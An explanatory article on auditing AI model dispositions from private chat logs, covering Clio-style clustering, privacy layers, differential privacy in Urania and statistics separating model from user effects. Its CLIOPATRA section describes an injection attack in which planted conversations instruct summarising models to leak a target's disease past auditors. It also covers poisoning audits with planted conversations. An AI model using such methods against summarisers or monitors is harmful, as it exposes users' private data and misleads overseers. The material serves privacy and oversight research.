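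Kempf and colleagues avoid the word "unusual" and ask only how two replies differ. They compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the newer one used more tables, a change that Google had not documented. Hardly anyone would have thought a single table strange, but a simple count confirmed the difference, as tables appeared in 0.7% of the older version's replies and 13.9% of the newer version's.

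Another approach is to analyze the two sides of the conversation separately. *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* describes an analysis of 100,000 transcripts from Google's Gemini. The researchers split each transcript into the user's messages, the model's reasoning and its replies. A language model listed 10 to 20 notable features of each piece without seeing the others, and a program clustered the features separately for each kind of piece. Some clusters of reasoning are relevant to the study of dispositions, such as one in which the model considered whether a scenario was real or role-play and another in which it got stuck in endless loops.

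The researchers then tried to predict the features of the reasoning and replies from those of the user's messages. They mostly failed, except in obvious cases such as replies in Portuguese to messages in Portuguese. This failure is weak evidence that the other features come from the model, because rare or inconsistently labelled features are hard to predict even when users do cause them.

The wording of a facet can also create a theme. Anthropic warns in an appendix that if Claude is asked for a problem in every conversation, it will find one. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, Claude is given a facet about users' attitudes to running and decides that someone who wants book recommendations prefers to sit still. Researchers can avoid this by allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or by filtering the conversations with a separate classifier before clustering them. Anthropic used such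 a filter when it looked for extreme happiness in early conversations with Claude Opus 4.

Cluster names can then exaggerate what the facet found. Clio's prompts slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps a safety team but distorts an audit. According to the appendix, ordinary agreement with a user may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats may be labelled "overconfidence".

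The size of a cluster is not a good estimate of prevalence either. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and a single behaviour can end up in several clusters if Claude describes it in different ways. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring prevalence and open-ended clusters for seeing what each category contains.

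Fixed categories have errors too, and these matter most when a theme is rare. Suppose that a model recognises 90% of the replies with bees but also wrongly reports bees in 1% of the others. In a million conversations it will count 1,800 real cases and 9,980 false ones, so the measured prevalence will be 1.18% instead of 0.2%. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for them:

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

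In this formula, p is the true prevalence, m is the measured prevalence, s is the share of real cases that the model detects, and f is the share of other cases that it wrongly counts. Here p is (0.01178 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), or 0.2%. The correction is sensitive to small errors in f. If the analyst assumed that f was 0.8% when it was actually 1%, the estimate would be 0.42%, about twice the true value.

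Measuring the error rates requires reading conversations, which is usually impossible when the transcripts are private. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot project in which three outside groups ran into this problem. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and each wrote its own questions. Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group, and the researchers received only the categories and their sizes. They had first tested the questions on WildChat, where they could read the transcripts. But people use WildChat more casually than Claude, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected a problem with the wording.

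The Oxford study is still one of the few to examine the model's behaviour in private conversations on this scale. Its early results link Claude's manner to the user's state. For instance, users tended to be more intellectually engaged when Claude was eccentric, though we can't tell from this whether the eccentricity engaged users or engaged users made Claude more eccentric. METR studied how much time Claude saves programmers, but its study design would also suit an audit of dispositions well. The sample came from a period that included the release of a new Claude model, so METR could use the same questions to compare conversations from before and after the release.

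### When the users' prompts are what converge

Some of the clearest patterns Clio has found across accounts came from the users. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues note that a search for matching text would have missed several such operations, but the conversation summaries were similar enough to end up in one cluster. For investigations like these, Anthropic switches off the aggregation threshold and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to accounts.

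Claude presumably gave the coordinated accounts very similar replies, and someone who saw only the replies could easily have mistaken the similarity for a disposition. An analyst studying dispositions should therefore look for the same clusters as the abuse team. The analyst can group users' opening messages to find the near-identical prompts, then count each group once.

Anthropic has also learned more about users than about Claude from monitoring new features. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. It then used Clio to look for harms that nobody had predicted in a large sample of conversations where Claude did so. It used the results to refine its safety measures and act against some accounts.

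*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion system in which a model summarised each exchange, then wrote a report on hundreds of summaries together, usually all from one user. This can expose a click farm, where each click on its own might be an ordinary test of a website. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list of harms didn't explicitly cover. Apart from known testers' activity, the worst behaviour it found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Sumers and colleagues did report one tendency of the model: Claude regularly refused requests that broke the rules. But they were already looking for refusals, so they didn't discover an unexpected disposition.

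### Other ways to group and search

K-means puts every text into some cluster, including texts that resemble nothing else. HDBSCAN, the most common alternative, can leave texts unclustered. It estimates how crowded the region around each text is from the distance to its nearest neighbours, links texts in crowded regions, and keeps the groups that persist as the required density rises. The IEEE Computer Society explains that the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of clusters and that isolated texts count as noise. This should help with a rare theme, because 1,600 similar answers about bees would form a dense group whatever the other answers were like. But if the summaries described the bees in many different ways, HDBSCAN might discard them as noise. Kempf and colleagues used HDBSCAN to cluster differences between models. Tamkin and colleagues tried it for Clio's hierarchy but got better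 results with Claude.

Another solution is to change the embeddings. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) write in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that ordinary embeddings give the analyst little control over which property texts are clustered by. They run each text through a language model, then use a sparse autoencoder to translate the model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, each of which tends to correspond to one recognisable concept. An analyst who wants to cluster texts by tone, for example, can keep only the features related to tone.

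In one test, researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations of features, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 others. Their method recovered the combinations. A language model that read the texts directly found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts. The method also uncovered a narrow disposition in Tulu-3, an openly published model, which wrote "I hope it is correct" when given maths problems in a special format. It had learned this habit from its training data.

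Two systems from 2024 give each category an explicit definition. LLooM, by Lam and colleagues, performs what they call concept induction. A language model condenses the texts, a program clusters the results, and the language model turns each cluster into a concept with a written test that it can apply to every text. TnT-LLM, by Wan and colleagues, uses a language model to draft a list of categories and revise it as it processes more texts. TnT-LLM then trains a small classifier, which takes little compute to run, on the language model's labels. Such definitions help in studying dispositions because an analyst can settle them using one set of conversations and then count matching cases in another.

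When a theme has fixed wording, counting words is simpler than the methods above and usually more accurate. The analyst doesn't need to suspect a particular word in advance, because a program can count every word in the replies of two versions of a model and list those whose rates changed most. With 100,000 words to compare, some rates will change by chance, so the analyst should check the leading candidates on fresh data. This method would quickly find a name like Elias, but it could miss a persona that uses different words each time.

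Once someone has noticed and named a behaviour, researchers can estimate how common it is by searching for it directly, without clustering. Docent and Inspect Scout let researchers describe a behaviour in words and have a language model search a set of transcripts for it. StringSight, an open-source tool, can either extract behaviours from replies and cluster them or check the replies against a list that the researcher supplies.

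### Which companies look at the model's side?

Most of what providers publish from these systems in 2026 is about users. OpenAI's Signals, for example, regularly releases data on how people in different regions and age groups adopt and use ChatGPT, but a change in ChatGPT's own behavior wouldn't necessarily appear in it. Companies that build products on other firms' models can look for themes in the replies alone by using Datadog's *Cluster Map*, a commercial monitoring tool that clusters inputs and outputs separately.

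Anthropic has used Clio to study its models' behaviour in at least one assessment. According to published notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used Clio to gather data on the emotions the model expressed while outside organisations had early access. It also identified kinds of conversation on Claude.ai that drew negative, neutral or positive emotion from existing models, and used them as starting points for simulated conversations. This is close to an audit of dispositions, although the analysts chose emotion as the theme beforehand.

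Google's researchers have concentrated on stronger privacy. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* presents a method that clusters conversations, extracts keywords, and mathematically limits how much any one conversation can influence the result. *Urania* (2025) describes such a system, which outputs only keywords that several conversations share. A habit like the bees could appear in the output if enough of its keywords matched across conversations, but a theme with no common vocabulary might not appear at all.

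## What does privacy protection hide, and how well does it protect?

Systems that summarise private conversations deliberately discard detail, and some of that detail is evidence about the model. Clio has four layers of protection. First, the model that describes each conversation is instructed to leave out contact details and all proper nouns, including names and places. Second, Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Third, the model that names each cluster should also leave out private information. Fourth, an auditor model rates each cluster's name and description from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (could identify nobody). Clio deletes clusters rated 1 or 2, which could identify a person or a particular organisation. It keeps those rated 3, which can still narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

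Tamkin and colleagues used the auditor to check a sample of 5,000 conversations at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. No cluster description scored 3 or below. In a separate test, the auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 descriptions.

This is a smaller test than it sounds, because the last stage rates clusters rather than conversations. If the clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in the paper's cost estimate, there were only about 50 clusters. Finding no leaks in 50 clusters is compatible with a leak rate of up to 6%. A table in the paper gives the sample as 25,000 conversations, which would lower that limit to about 1%. The third layer may also be weaker than the paper claims. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the published prompt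 for naming clusters doesn't mention privacy.

A few authorised staff can trace the results of safety investigations to accounts, and these investigations use neither the auditor nor the thresholds. Anthropic's safety team might therefore see a theme too rare to appear in the company's research results, although the team looks for misuse rather than quirks of the model.

### The cost of a minimum cluster size

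Anthropic doesn't publish its thresholds. In its tests of Clio, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) uses a minimum of 50 conversations, a convenient figure for working out what a threshold hides.

Suppose a theme occurs in 1 of every 20,000 conversations. A sample of a million contains 50 cases on average, but the number varies by chance and reaches 50 in only 52% of samples. Even that figure assumes that all the cases end up in one cluster. If the model that reads the transcripts misses a fifth of them, the theme passes in only 7% of samples. If it describes half of them one way and half another, so that they form two clusters, the chance that either cluster reaches 50 is below 1 in 50,000.

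To pass 95% of the time under the best conditions, a theme has to occur in about 1 of every 16,000 conversations. For a sample of 250,000, the size each outside group received in Anthropic's pilot, the figure is 1 in 4,000.

The spiral personas would probably have failed such a test. Even at the top of Lopez's estimate, 1 in 80,000 users, a sample of one conversation from each of a million users would include only about 12 people with such a persona. In early testing of Claude Opus 4, about 69 of 250,000 conversations formed a cluster of recursive conversations about consciousness. That cluster would have passed, but it would almost certainly have failed in a sample half that size.

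Anthropic says it merges some clusters that are too small to publish on their own instead of dropping them, so a published cluster may combine distinct activities. A rare theme could be included in a merged cluster without appearing in the cluster's name.

The minimum also applies when an analyst divides the conversations by a second facet. This is a serious problem for the study of dispositions, because some of the best evidence for a disposition is that a theme appears in unrelated tasks. An analyst needs at least 1,000 cases to show the theme in 20 kinds of task with at least 50 cases in each. In a million conversations, that means a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, 20 times the rate at which the theme had an even chance of appearing at all.

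An analyst who already has a theme in mind can avoid part of the problem by asking a yes-or-no question, which puts every case of the theme in one category however the model would have described it. If that category falls below the minimum, the analyst can sometimes recover its size by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, so one conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic regards this as a privacy harm only if it helps reveal something about an identifiable person or group.

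Reviewers also remove material by hand. In the pilot, Anthropic redacted or withheld 1.8% to 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study, not counting one Oxford facet that it dropped entirely. It generally shared clusters that described misuse, but redacted those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. This is reasonable, but it can hide a copied prompt that explains why many users got the same strange behaviour.

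### One heavy user or fifty people

A minimum number of accounts is useful to an auditor even apart from privacy. The 19 people in the study of delusional spirals had 4,761 conversations between them, or about 250 each. If a threshold required only 50 conversations, one such person could meet it five times over, and their highly correlated chats would look like a widespread theme. A threshold of 50 accounts would prevent this, because even all 19 people together couldn't meet it.

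However, 50 accounts may belong to fewer than 50 people, or their owners may all have pasted in the same prompt. The coordinated accounts that Anthropic found with Clio could easily have passed such a threshold. An auditor still has to group similar opening messages before treating the accounts as independent.

### Do private details get through?

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested how easily cluster summaries leak private strings. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted canaries (invented email addresses, telephone numbers and similar strings) in about 60% of them. A simple program then clustered the conversations and illustrated each cluster with quotations from its conversations. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 leaked at least one.

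Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and used a program to remove text that looked like an email address, a telephone number, a postcode or a canary. No canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The 22 withheld clusters had held only about 7% of the canaries and, since the canaries were planted at random, presumably about 7% of the conversations. The threshold therefore hid many of the rarer topics, where an auditor would look for something unexpected.

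We can't infer much from the result about how often Clio leaks, because Clio doesn't quote conversations. Mehta also applied the two defences together, so we can't tell how much either would have achieved alone. The redaction program was built to recognise canaries, whereas a real conversation might identify someone through an unusual combination of job, town and illness.

Even names can be hard for a model to recognise. Pham and colleagues collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put these names into short texts and asked 12 language models to find the personal information. GPT-5 recognised 97% of common American first names but only 72% of the unusual names. In a small survey that used names the models often missed, volunteers recognised 66% of them as people's names, compared with 97% of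 ordinary names.

The researchers then ran similar texts through Clio's published summary prompt, using Claude. On average, 3.9% of the summaries contained the unusual name despite the instruction to omit proper nouns. When the user had also asked the chatbot to keep the name exactly as written, the figure rose to 18.2%, because the summarising model sometimes followed the user's harmless request as though it were addressed to itself. Common names leaked in 7.6% of summaries with or without the request, mostly because some of them, such as Austin and Virginia, are also places.

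Most of these first-layer failures would never reach a published description. A name in one summary would usually disappear when a model described the whole cluster. The auditor could catch others, but it was less reliable for unusual names. When the request caused a leak, the auditor's rating did not drop in about 10% of cases for unusual names and 0.6% for common ones. People with uncommon names therefore get less protection from both layers.

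### An attacker who plants conversations

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get through several layers of privacy protection at once. In their scenario, the attacker wants to learn which disease a particular person discussed with a chatbot. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of 47 possible diseases. The attacker also knows which models Clio uses and the minimum cluster size, and can open a few accounts and read the published cluster descriptions.

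The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's and contain instructions for the models that will summarise them. If the attack works, the planted conversations join the target's in one cluster and bring it up to the minimum number of conversations, even though it contains only one real patient. The summarising model then includes the target's disease in its description of the cluster.

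The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, not the live system. For each of 100 invented patients, they mixed an invented medical conversation with 1,000 conversations from WildChat. Guessing from the known facts alone gave the right disease for 22% of the patients. The table shows the attack's results with four families of models in the copy of Clio.

| Models in the copy of Clio | Right disease, using a text search | Right disease, using a language model | Disease extracted without guessing |
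|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 42% | 20% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% |

In the first two columns, the attacker guesses whenever the descriptions reveal nothing. In the last column, the attacker answers only after finding the disease in a description, and those answers were almost always right. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, although Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude. With Claude, the attack extracted the disease of about one patient in six.

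Larger samples made the attack much harder. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Clio used Claude, the share of diseases extracted without guessing fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Anthropic's studies use at least 250,000 conversations. But privacy protection has to work for each person, and with 100,000 conversations it still failed in 2% of cases.

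The auditor did not stop the attack, which extracted a disease from 163 cluster descriptions across the four families. The auditor rated none of those descriptions below 3 and gave more than half of them a 5. Using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the auditor made no difference. The auditor's instructions, which Annamalai and colleagues reprint, partly explain this. Under those instructions, a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts counts as fully private because it contains nothing that identifies the user. The auditor also treated age, gender and illness as general information, although together they were enough for the attack to work when the attacker already knew most of them.

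Human reviewers may also miss such descriptions. In another version of the attack, the planted instructions made the description look like an ordinary request about a research paper. With Claude, this version extracted the disease in 25% of cases, compared with 26% for the undisguised attack under the same conditions. The researchers didn't test whether actual reviewers would catch the disguised descriptions.

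### Anthropic's response

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. They say the company acknowledged the overall risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and was considering better filters and tighter access to Clio.

Anthropic gave a fuller response in August 2026, in the appendix on its pilot for outside researchers. It says an attacker could plant conversations, but considers the effort "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes a study's dates and questions only afterwards, so an attacker would have to guess when to plant conversations and what to put in them. The conversations would then have to be randomly sampled, form a cluster, and get past both the auditor and human reviewers.

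Random sampling is probably the strongest of these obstacles. If a study samples 1 in 100 conversations, an attacker has to plant about 5,000 to get 50 into the sample. The target's conversation also has only a 1% chance of being selected, and planting more conversations doesn't change that. The tests in *CLIOPATRA* always included the target's conversation.

Anthropic also gave the pilot's clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through distinctive phrases in its description. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially in future studies.

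Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't rule out their attack, because the specialists studied finished results and couldn't plant conversations beforehand. They add that outside researchers, or people those researchers know, might learn a study's design and dates in advance. Nobody has shown that the attack works on the live system, but the criticism is fair, because the Imperial College result is evidence only about people who read what Anthropic publishes.

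Someone could also plant conversations to mislead an auditor, either by making a topic look larger or by creating a cluster. Anthropic classifies this as a threat to research, not privacy, and thinks it impractical for the same reasons as the privacy attack. It would be easier in one respect, because it doesn't depend on a particular person's conversation entering the sample. Someone who wanted a model to appear obsessed with spirals would only need to plant enough conversations, from enough accounts, to pass the threshold.

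### What differential privacy guarantees

Clio's protection depends on how well its models follow instructions. Differential privacy instead limits mathematically how much one person's data can affect what a system publishes. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

for every set of possible outputs E and every pair of datasets x and x′ that differ by one record. For chat data, a record is usually one conversation. If ε is small, the published results would be almost equally likely whether or not the dataset included a given conversation.

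With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including the conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. If an attacker initially thought there was a 1% chance that the conversation was in the data, the results could raise this to at most about 2.7%. With ε = 25, the factor is about 72 billion, so the guarantee is practically worthless. The other number, δ, allows an exception to the limit and is usually tiny, such as 1 in 100,000.

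To publish a count under this guarantee, a program adds a random whole number z, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Removing one conversation changes the true count by 1, which changes the probability of publishing any given figure by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the published count is within 2 of the true count about 93% of the time, so a single count of 50 remains usable.

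A guarantee that covers each conversation separately is much weaker for someone with many conversations. If ε = 1 for each conversation, a person with 20 conversations has a combined ε of 20, so including their data could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to nearly 500 million. User-level protection covers everything a person contributed. To give this person an ε of 1, the program can add enough noise to hide all 20 conversations, which produces a typical error of about 28 cases. That error hardly matters for a theme with 2,000 cases, but it is more than half the count for a theme with 50.

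Alternatively, the program can keep only one conversation per user, which keeps the typical error at about 1.4. This would suit an auditor because heavy users could no longer dominate the count. But it would reduce the sample and could miss a theme that appears in only a few of each person's conversations.

### How Urania works

Google's researchers built *Urania* to produce summaries like Clio's with a formal guarantee. It has four steps.

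1. A language model summarises each conversation, and another model turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A differentially private version of k-means calculates the cluster centres, and the program assigns each conversation to the nearest one. The assignments stay secret.
3. The program adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold. For the others, it takes a sample of conversations, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list. The program adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
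4. A language model writes a description of each cluster from its keywords, without seeing any of the conversations.

The last step can't weaken the guarantee, because nothing calculated solely from differentially private results can reveal more than those results do. The language model in the third step may still misread a conversation or follow an instruction planted in it, but it can only choose words from the list, at most five per conversation.

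The fixed list also determines which themes *Urania* can find. If the list comes from the private conversations, a word has to appear in enough of them to be included. With ε = 1, δ = 1 in 100,000 and up to five words per conversation, *Urania*'s formula requires a noisy count above 55. This is close to the minimum of 50 in the earlier example, so a formal guarantee doesn't necessarily require a much higher threshold than an informal one.

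However, a language model then reduces several thousand candidate words to about 200, and it is told to prefer common and representative ones. A word like "honeycomb" could pass the formal threshold and still be dropped at this step. An auditor who already suspected the theme could add the word to the list without weakening privacy, because the suspicion didn't come from the private data.

The researchers compared *Urania* with a simplified copy of Clio on conversations from LMSYS-1M-Chat. The total ε in the table is the sum of the ε values for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list. Topic overlap is the share of the simplified copy's topics that *Urania* also found.

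| Researchers' name for the setting | Total ε | Topic overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 |

Even the high-privacy setting allows a factor of about 150, and it lost more than 90% of the topics. The researchers attribute the loss mainly to the private clustering, which placed many cluster centres far from any conversations. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting that still had a privacy guarantee to about 300 at the strongest.

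The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio-like system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while *Urania* put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model that compared the two systems' summaries nevertheless chose *Urania*'s 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, since both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored their summaries separately.

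A small privacy test was also inconclusive. The researchers ran both systems on 100 artificial conversations, and in half of the runs, one of the conversations was about a medical problem. They then tried to tell from the summaries whether that conversation had been included. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.58 using the Clio-like system's summaries and 0.53 using *Urania*'s. With 200 runs, a difference that small could easily be chance.

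Annamalai and colleagues tested *Urania* under harder conditions. They gave it the list of diseases as its keywords, which is the worst case for privacy, and ran their attack with five known symptoms. With Claude and ε = 25, only 48% of the diseases that the attacker found in the descriptions were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50, 65% were correct. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description, so the attacker could no longer trust the descriptions.

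The formal guarantee can't explain this success, because it provides almost no protection at such high values of ε. The noise was another practical obstacle, and a better attack might overcome it. The noise can also mislead auditors. If it happens to push an empty cluster past *Urania*'s size threshold, the program gives that cluster random keywords, so a published theme might not come from any conversation.

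### Layers or guarantees?

Tamkin and colleagues decided against a formal privacy guarantee because such guarantees are hard to apply to rich written descriptions. They rely instead on several imperfect layers, assuming that a private detail is unlikely to get past all of them. This works best if the layers fail independently, but the three layers other than the aggregation threshold all use language models, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures may be correlated. For example, if each of those three layers missed 5% of leaks, 1 in 8,000 leaks would get past all three if the failures were independent, but 1 in 20 would if every layer missed the same ones.

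*CLIOPATRA* shows that an attacker can create such correlated failures deliberately. The case against relying on layers is therefore strong when attackers can plant conversations, and weaker when they can only read the results. Peter Kairouz of Google Research co-wrote *CLIOPATRA*, *Urania* and the study of names, so much of this criticism comes from people developing the alternative. Clio's prompts are public, though, so others can repeat the tests.

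Other companies have made different compromises. Annamalai and colleagues describe an OpenAI system that removes personal details, sorts conversations into predefined categories, and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Because the system produces no free-form descriptions, it is much less likely to leak private details, but it also can't reveal themes that have no category. Annamalai and colleagues think an attacker could still get around the 100-user minimum by planting conversations. They say systems from Microsoft and Google have the same kind of weakness, but they haven't tested any of the three.

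It seems sensible to use the two kinds of protection at different stages of studying dispositions. Finding an unexpected theme requires detailed descriptions, which *Urania* largely loses at its stronger privacy settings. A provider could keep those descriptions inside a restricted environment and use them only to choose and define a theme. It could then count the theme in fresh conversations, one per user, and publish the count with added noise. At ε = 1, the noise would be far smaller than the sampling error for any theme common enough to study.

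### Is aggregate monitoring still surveillance?

Even if nothing private leaked, some users would object to a company's models reading their conversations to look for patterns. Tamkin and colleagues recognise that people may find Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants. They also mention group privacy, since a description that identifies no individual can still reveal something sensitive about a community. Mehta worries about chilling effects, in which people stop asking for help with subjects such as domestic violence, immigration or misconduct at work because their questions might appear in published statistics. He doesn't measure how often this happens.

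Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and reports only broad patterns that represent a range of users. This can be true only when Clio is used for research, because safety investigations do lead back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio doesn't support analysis by location, that Anthropic consulted civil-society groups, and that publishing the method is better than building such a system in secret. They also argue that the public needs to know how people use AI. Anthropic makes the same argument in its appendix, where it warns that sharing no data would leave the world "navigating this technological change blind".

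These replies are reasonable answers to the fear of exposure, but neither they nor differential privacy removes the objection to being analysed at all. *Urania* still needs a language model to read every conversation, and acknowledges that it doesn't address the risks of collecting the data in one place. People who object to having their conversations read need a way to refuse.

Mehta recommends letting users opt out. Anthropic used a stricter rule for METR's study of programmers, which included only people who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. Either rule biases the sample if the people who refuse have different conversations from those who agree. For example, if 30% of all users opt out, but 60% of those whose chats contain a mystical persona do, the persona's measured prevalence will be about 57% of its true value, and a larger sample won't correct the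 error.

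## Does a theme come from the model or from what its users bring?

A count of a theme in private conversations shows how common it is, but not whether the model or its users introduced it. People use different models for different things. *State of AI* (2026) examined traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It found that programming and technology accounted for more than 80% of Claude's use, while role-play, casual chat and entertainment often accounted for more than two thirds of DeepSeek's. An analyst who compared the two sets of transcripts would find many more mentions of dragons in DeepSeek's, even if both models would reply to any given request in the same way.

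Users also choose among one company's models according to the task. Among paying users of Claude.ai, 55% choose Opus, Anthropic's most capable option at the time, for coding, but only 45% do for education, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Anthropic (2026) also found that people choose Opus for the kinds of work that normally pay higher wages. Conversations with two models therefore differ partly because users bring them different tasks.

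The cleanest way to tell is to change the model while keeping the conversations the same, but that requires generating new replies. An analyst can answer part of the question from existing transcripts by describing the user's side and the model's side separately and comparing similar conversations.

### The user's values and the model's

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement, such as requests for advice on changing careers. Claude read each conversation and answered separate questions about the values in the model's replies and those in the user's messages. The researchers defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that seems to influence a response, such as "historical accuracy" or "healthy boundaries". They found 3,307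 different values in the model's replies and 2,483 in the users' messages.

Claude could infer the model's values from its choices, but to protect privacy it recorded only the values that users stated explicitly. As a result, it found model values in all but 1.4% of the conversations and user values in only 45.1%. If someone asks for a gloomy poem without saying that they value melancholy, Claude records no user value and the model's melancholy looks unprompted. This difference in standards makes the model's share look larger than it is.

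A third question was how the model responded to the user's values. The table gives each type of response as a share of all the subjective conversations. The last column shows how often the model expressed the same value as the user when the user had expressed one. Huang and colleagues call this mirroring and measured it in a separate sample.

| Model's response to the user's values | Share of conversations | Mirroring |
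|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 20.1% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 20.1% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Reframing (accepts the concern but redirects it) | 6.6% | 15.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 9.2% |
| Strong resistance, including refusals | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| No user values to respond to | 35.7% | 0.0% |

The support figures suggest that Claude tends to go along with its users, but they are poor evidence that it favours any particular value. Users said they valued authenticity in 3.8% of the conversations, Claude expressed it in 6.0%, and both did so in 1.65%. Claude therefore expressed authenticity about 43% of the time when the user had stated it (1.65/3.8) and about 4.5% of the time otherwise. If twice as many users stated it, Claude's 6.0% would rise to about 7.5% without any change in the model.

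Even the gap between 43% and 4.5% isn't due only to what users said. Users stated authenticity as a value most often when they wanted marketing copy, fiction or career materials, and Claude may tend to mention it in such tasks anyway. The study also doesn't record who voiced a value first, so in some conversations the user may have been repeating what the model said.

Resistance is better evidence of a disposition, because the user didn't supply the value that the model expressed. When users valued "rule-breaking", for example, Claude disproportionately responded with "ethical integrity" and "harm prevention". The rate at which Claude resists a given kind of request is more useful than the overall rate of 3.0%, which depends heavily on how many people make such requests. Reframing is intermediate evidence, since the model redirects a concern that the user raised.

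Values that appear at similar rates in every kind of task are also good evidence of a theme that comes from the model. Huang and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a value's rate across tasks divided by its average rate. The steadiest values were transparency (1.23), helpfulness (1.30) and thoroughness (1.42). Even these values depended a good deal on the task, since a coefficient above 1 means that the standard deviation is larger than the average. We would also expect nearly any AI assistant to express them.

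For some requests, it isn't clear whether the values expressed in a reply are the model's or the user's. If a user asks for a prayer, the reply will express religious devotion, but Huang and colleagues doubt that we should attribute the devotion to Claude. The same problem would arise if a user asked the model to play a mystical persona.

### Measuring an excess

To find which values go with which tasks, Huang and colleagues used adjusted residuals. The method works equally well for a theme and a model. The analyst makes a table with themes in the rows and models in the columns, and calculates for each cell

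r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p_row)(1 − p_col))

O is the number of conversations observed in the cell. E is the number we would expect if the theme were unrelated to the model. It equals the row total times the column total, divided by the total number of conversations. p_row is the share of all conversations that contain the theme, and p_col is the share that belong to the model. If the theme and the model are unrelated and the conversations are independent, r varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.

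Suppose that 10,000 conversations are split equally between models A and B. The theme occurs in 200 of them, and 140 of those are with A. We would expect 100 of the 200 to be with A, so

r = (140 − 100) / √(100 × 0.98 × 0.5) = 40/7 ≈ 5.7

An excess this large would almost never occur by chance. It also passes the stricter test of Huang and colleagues, who required a residual of at least 4.33 because they compared 3,307 values at a time. That threshold keeps the chance of any false alarm across the set to about 5%.

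A large residual is strong evidence of a difference, but the difference itself may be small. With four times as many conversations and the same percentages, r in this example would double to 11.4. The rates are therefore worth reporting too, and here they are 2.8% for A and 1.2% for B.

The calculation also treats every conversation as independent. If each user contributed five conversations with a correlation of 0.25 between them, the variance would double (1 + 4 × 0.25), and r would fall to about 4.0, below the stricter threshold. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) analyzed 202 conversations from four users and found that eight of the 35 associations that had passed its main test changed sign when a particular user was left out.

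### The same excess from the users alone

Now suppose that 1,400 of A's 5,000 conversations are about spiritual matters, but only 600 of B's are. The theme occurs in 10% of spiritual conversations with either model and in no other conversations. A then has 140 cases and B has 60, as before, and r is still 5.7. The whole difference comes from what the users wanted to talk about. Statisticians call the topic a confounder because it is related to both the choice of model and the theme.

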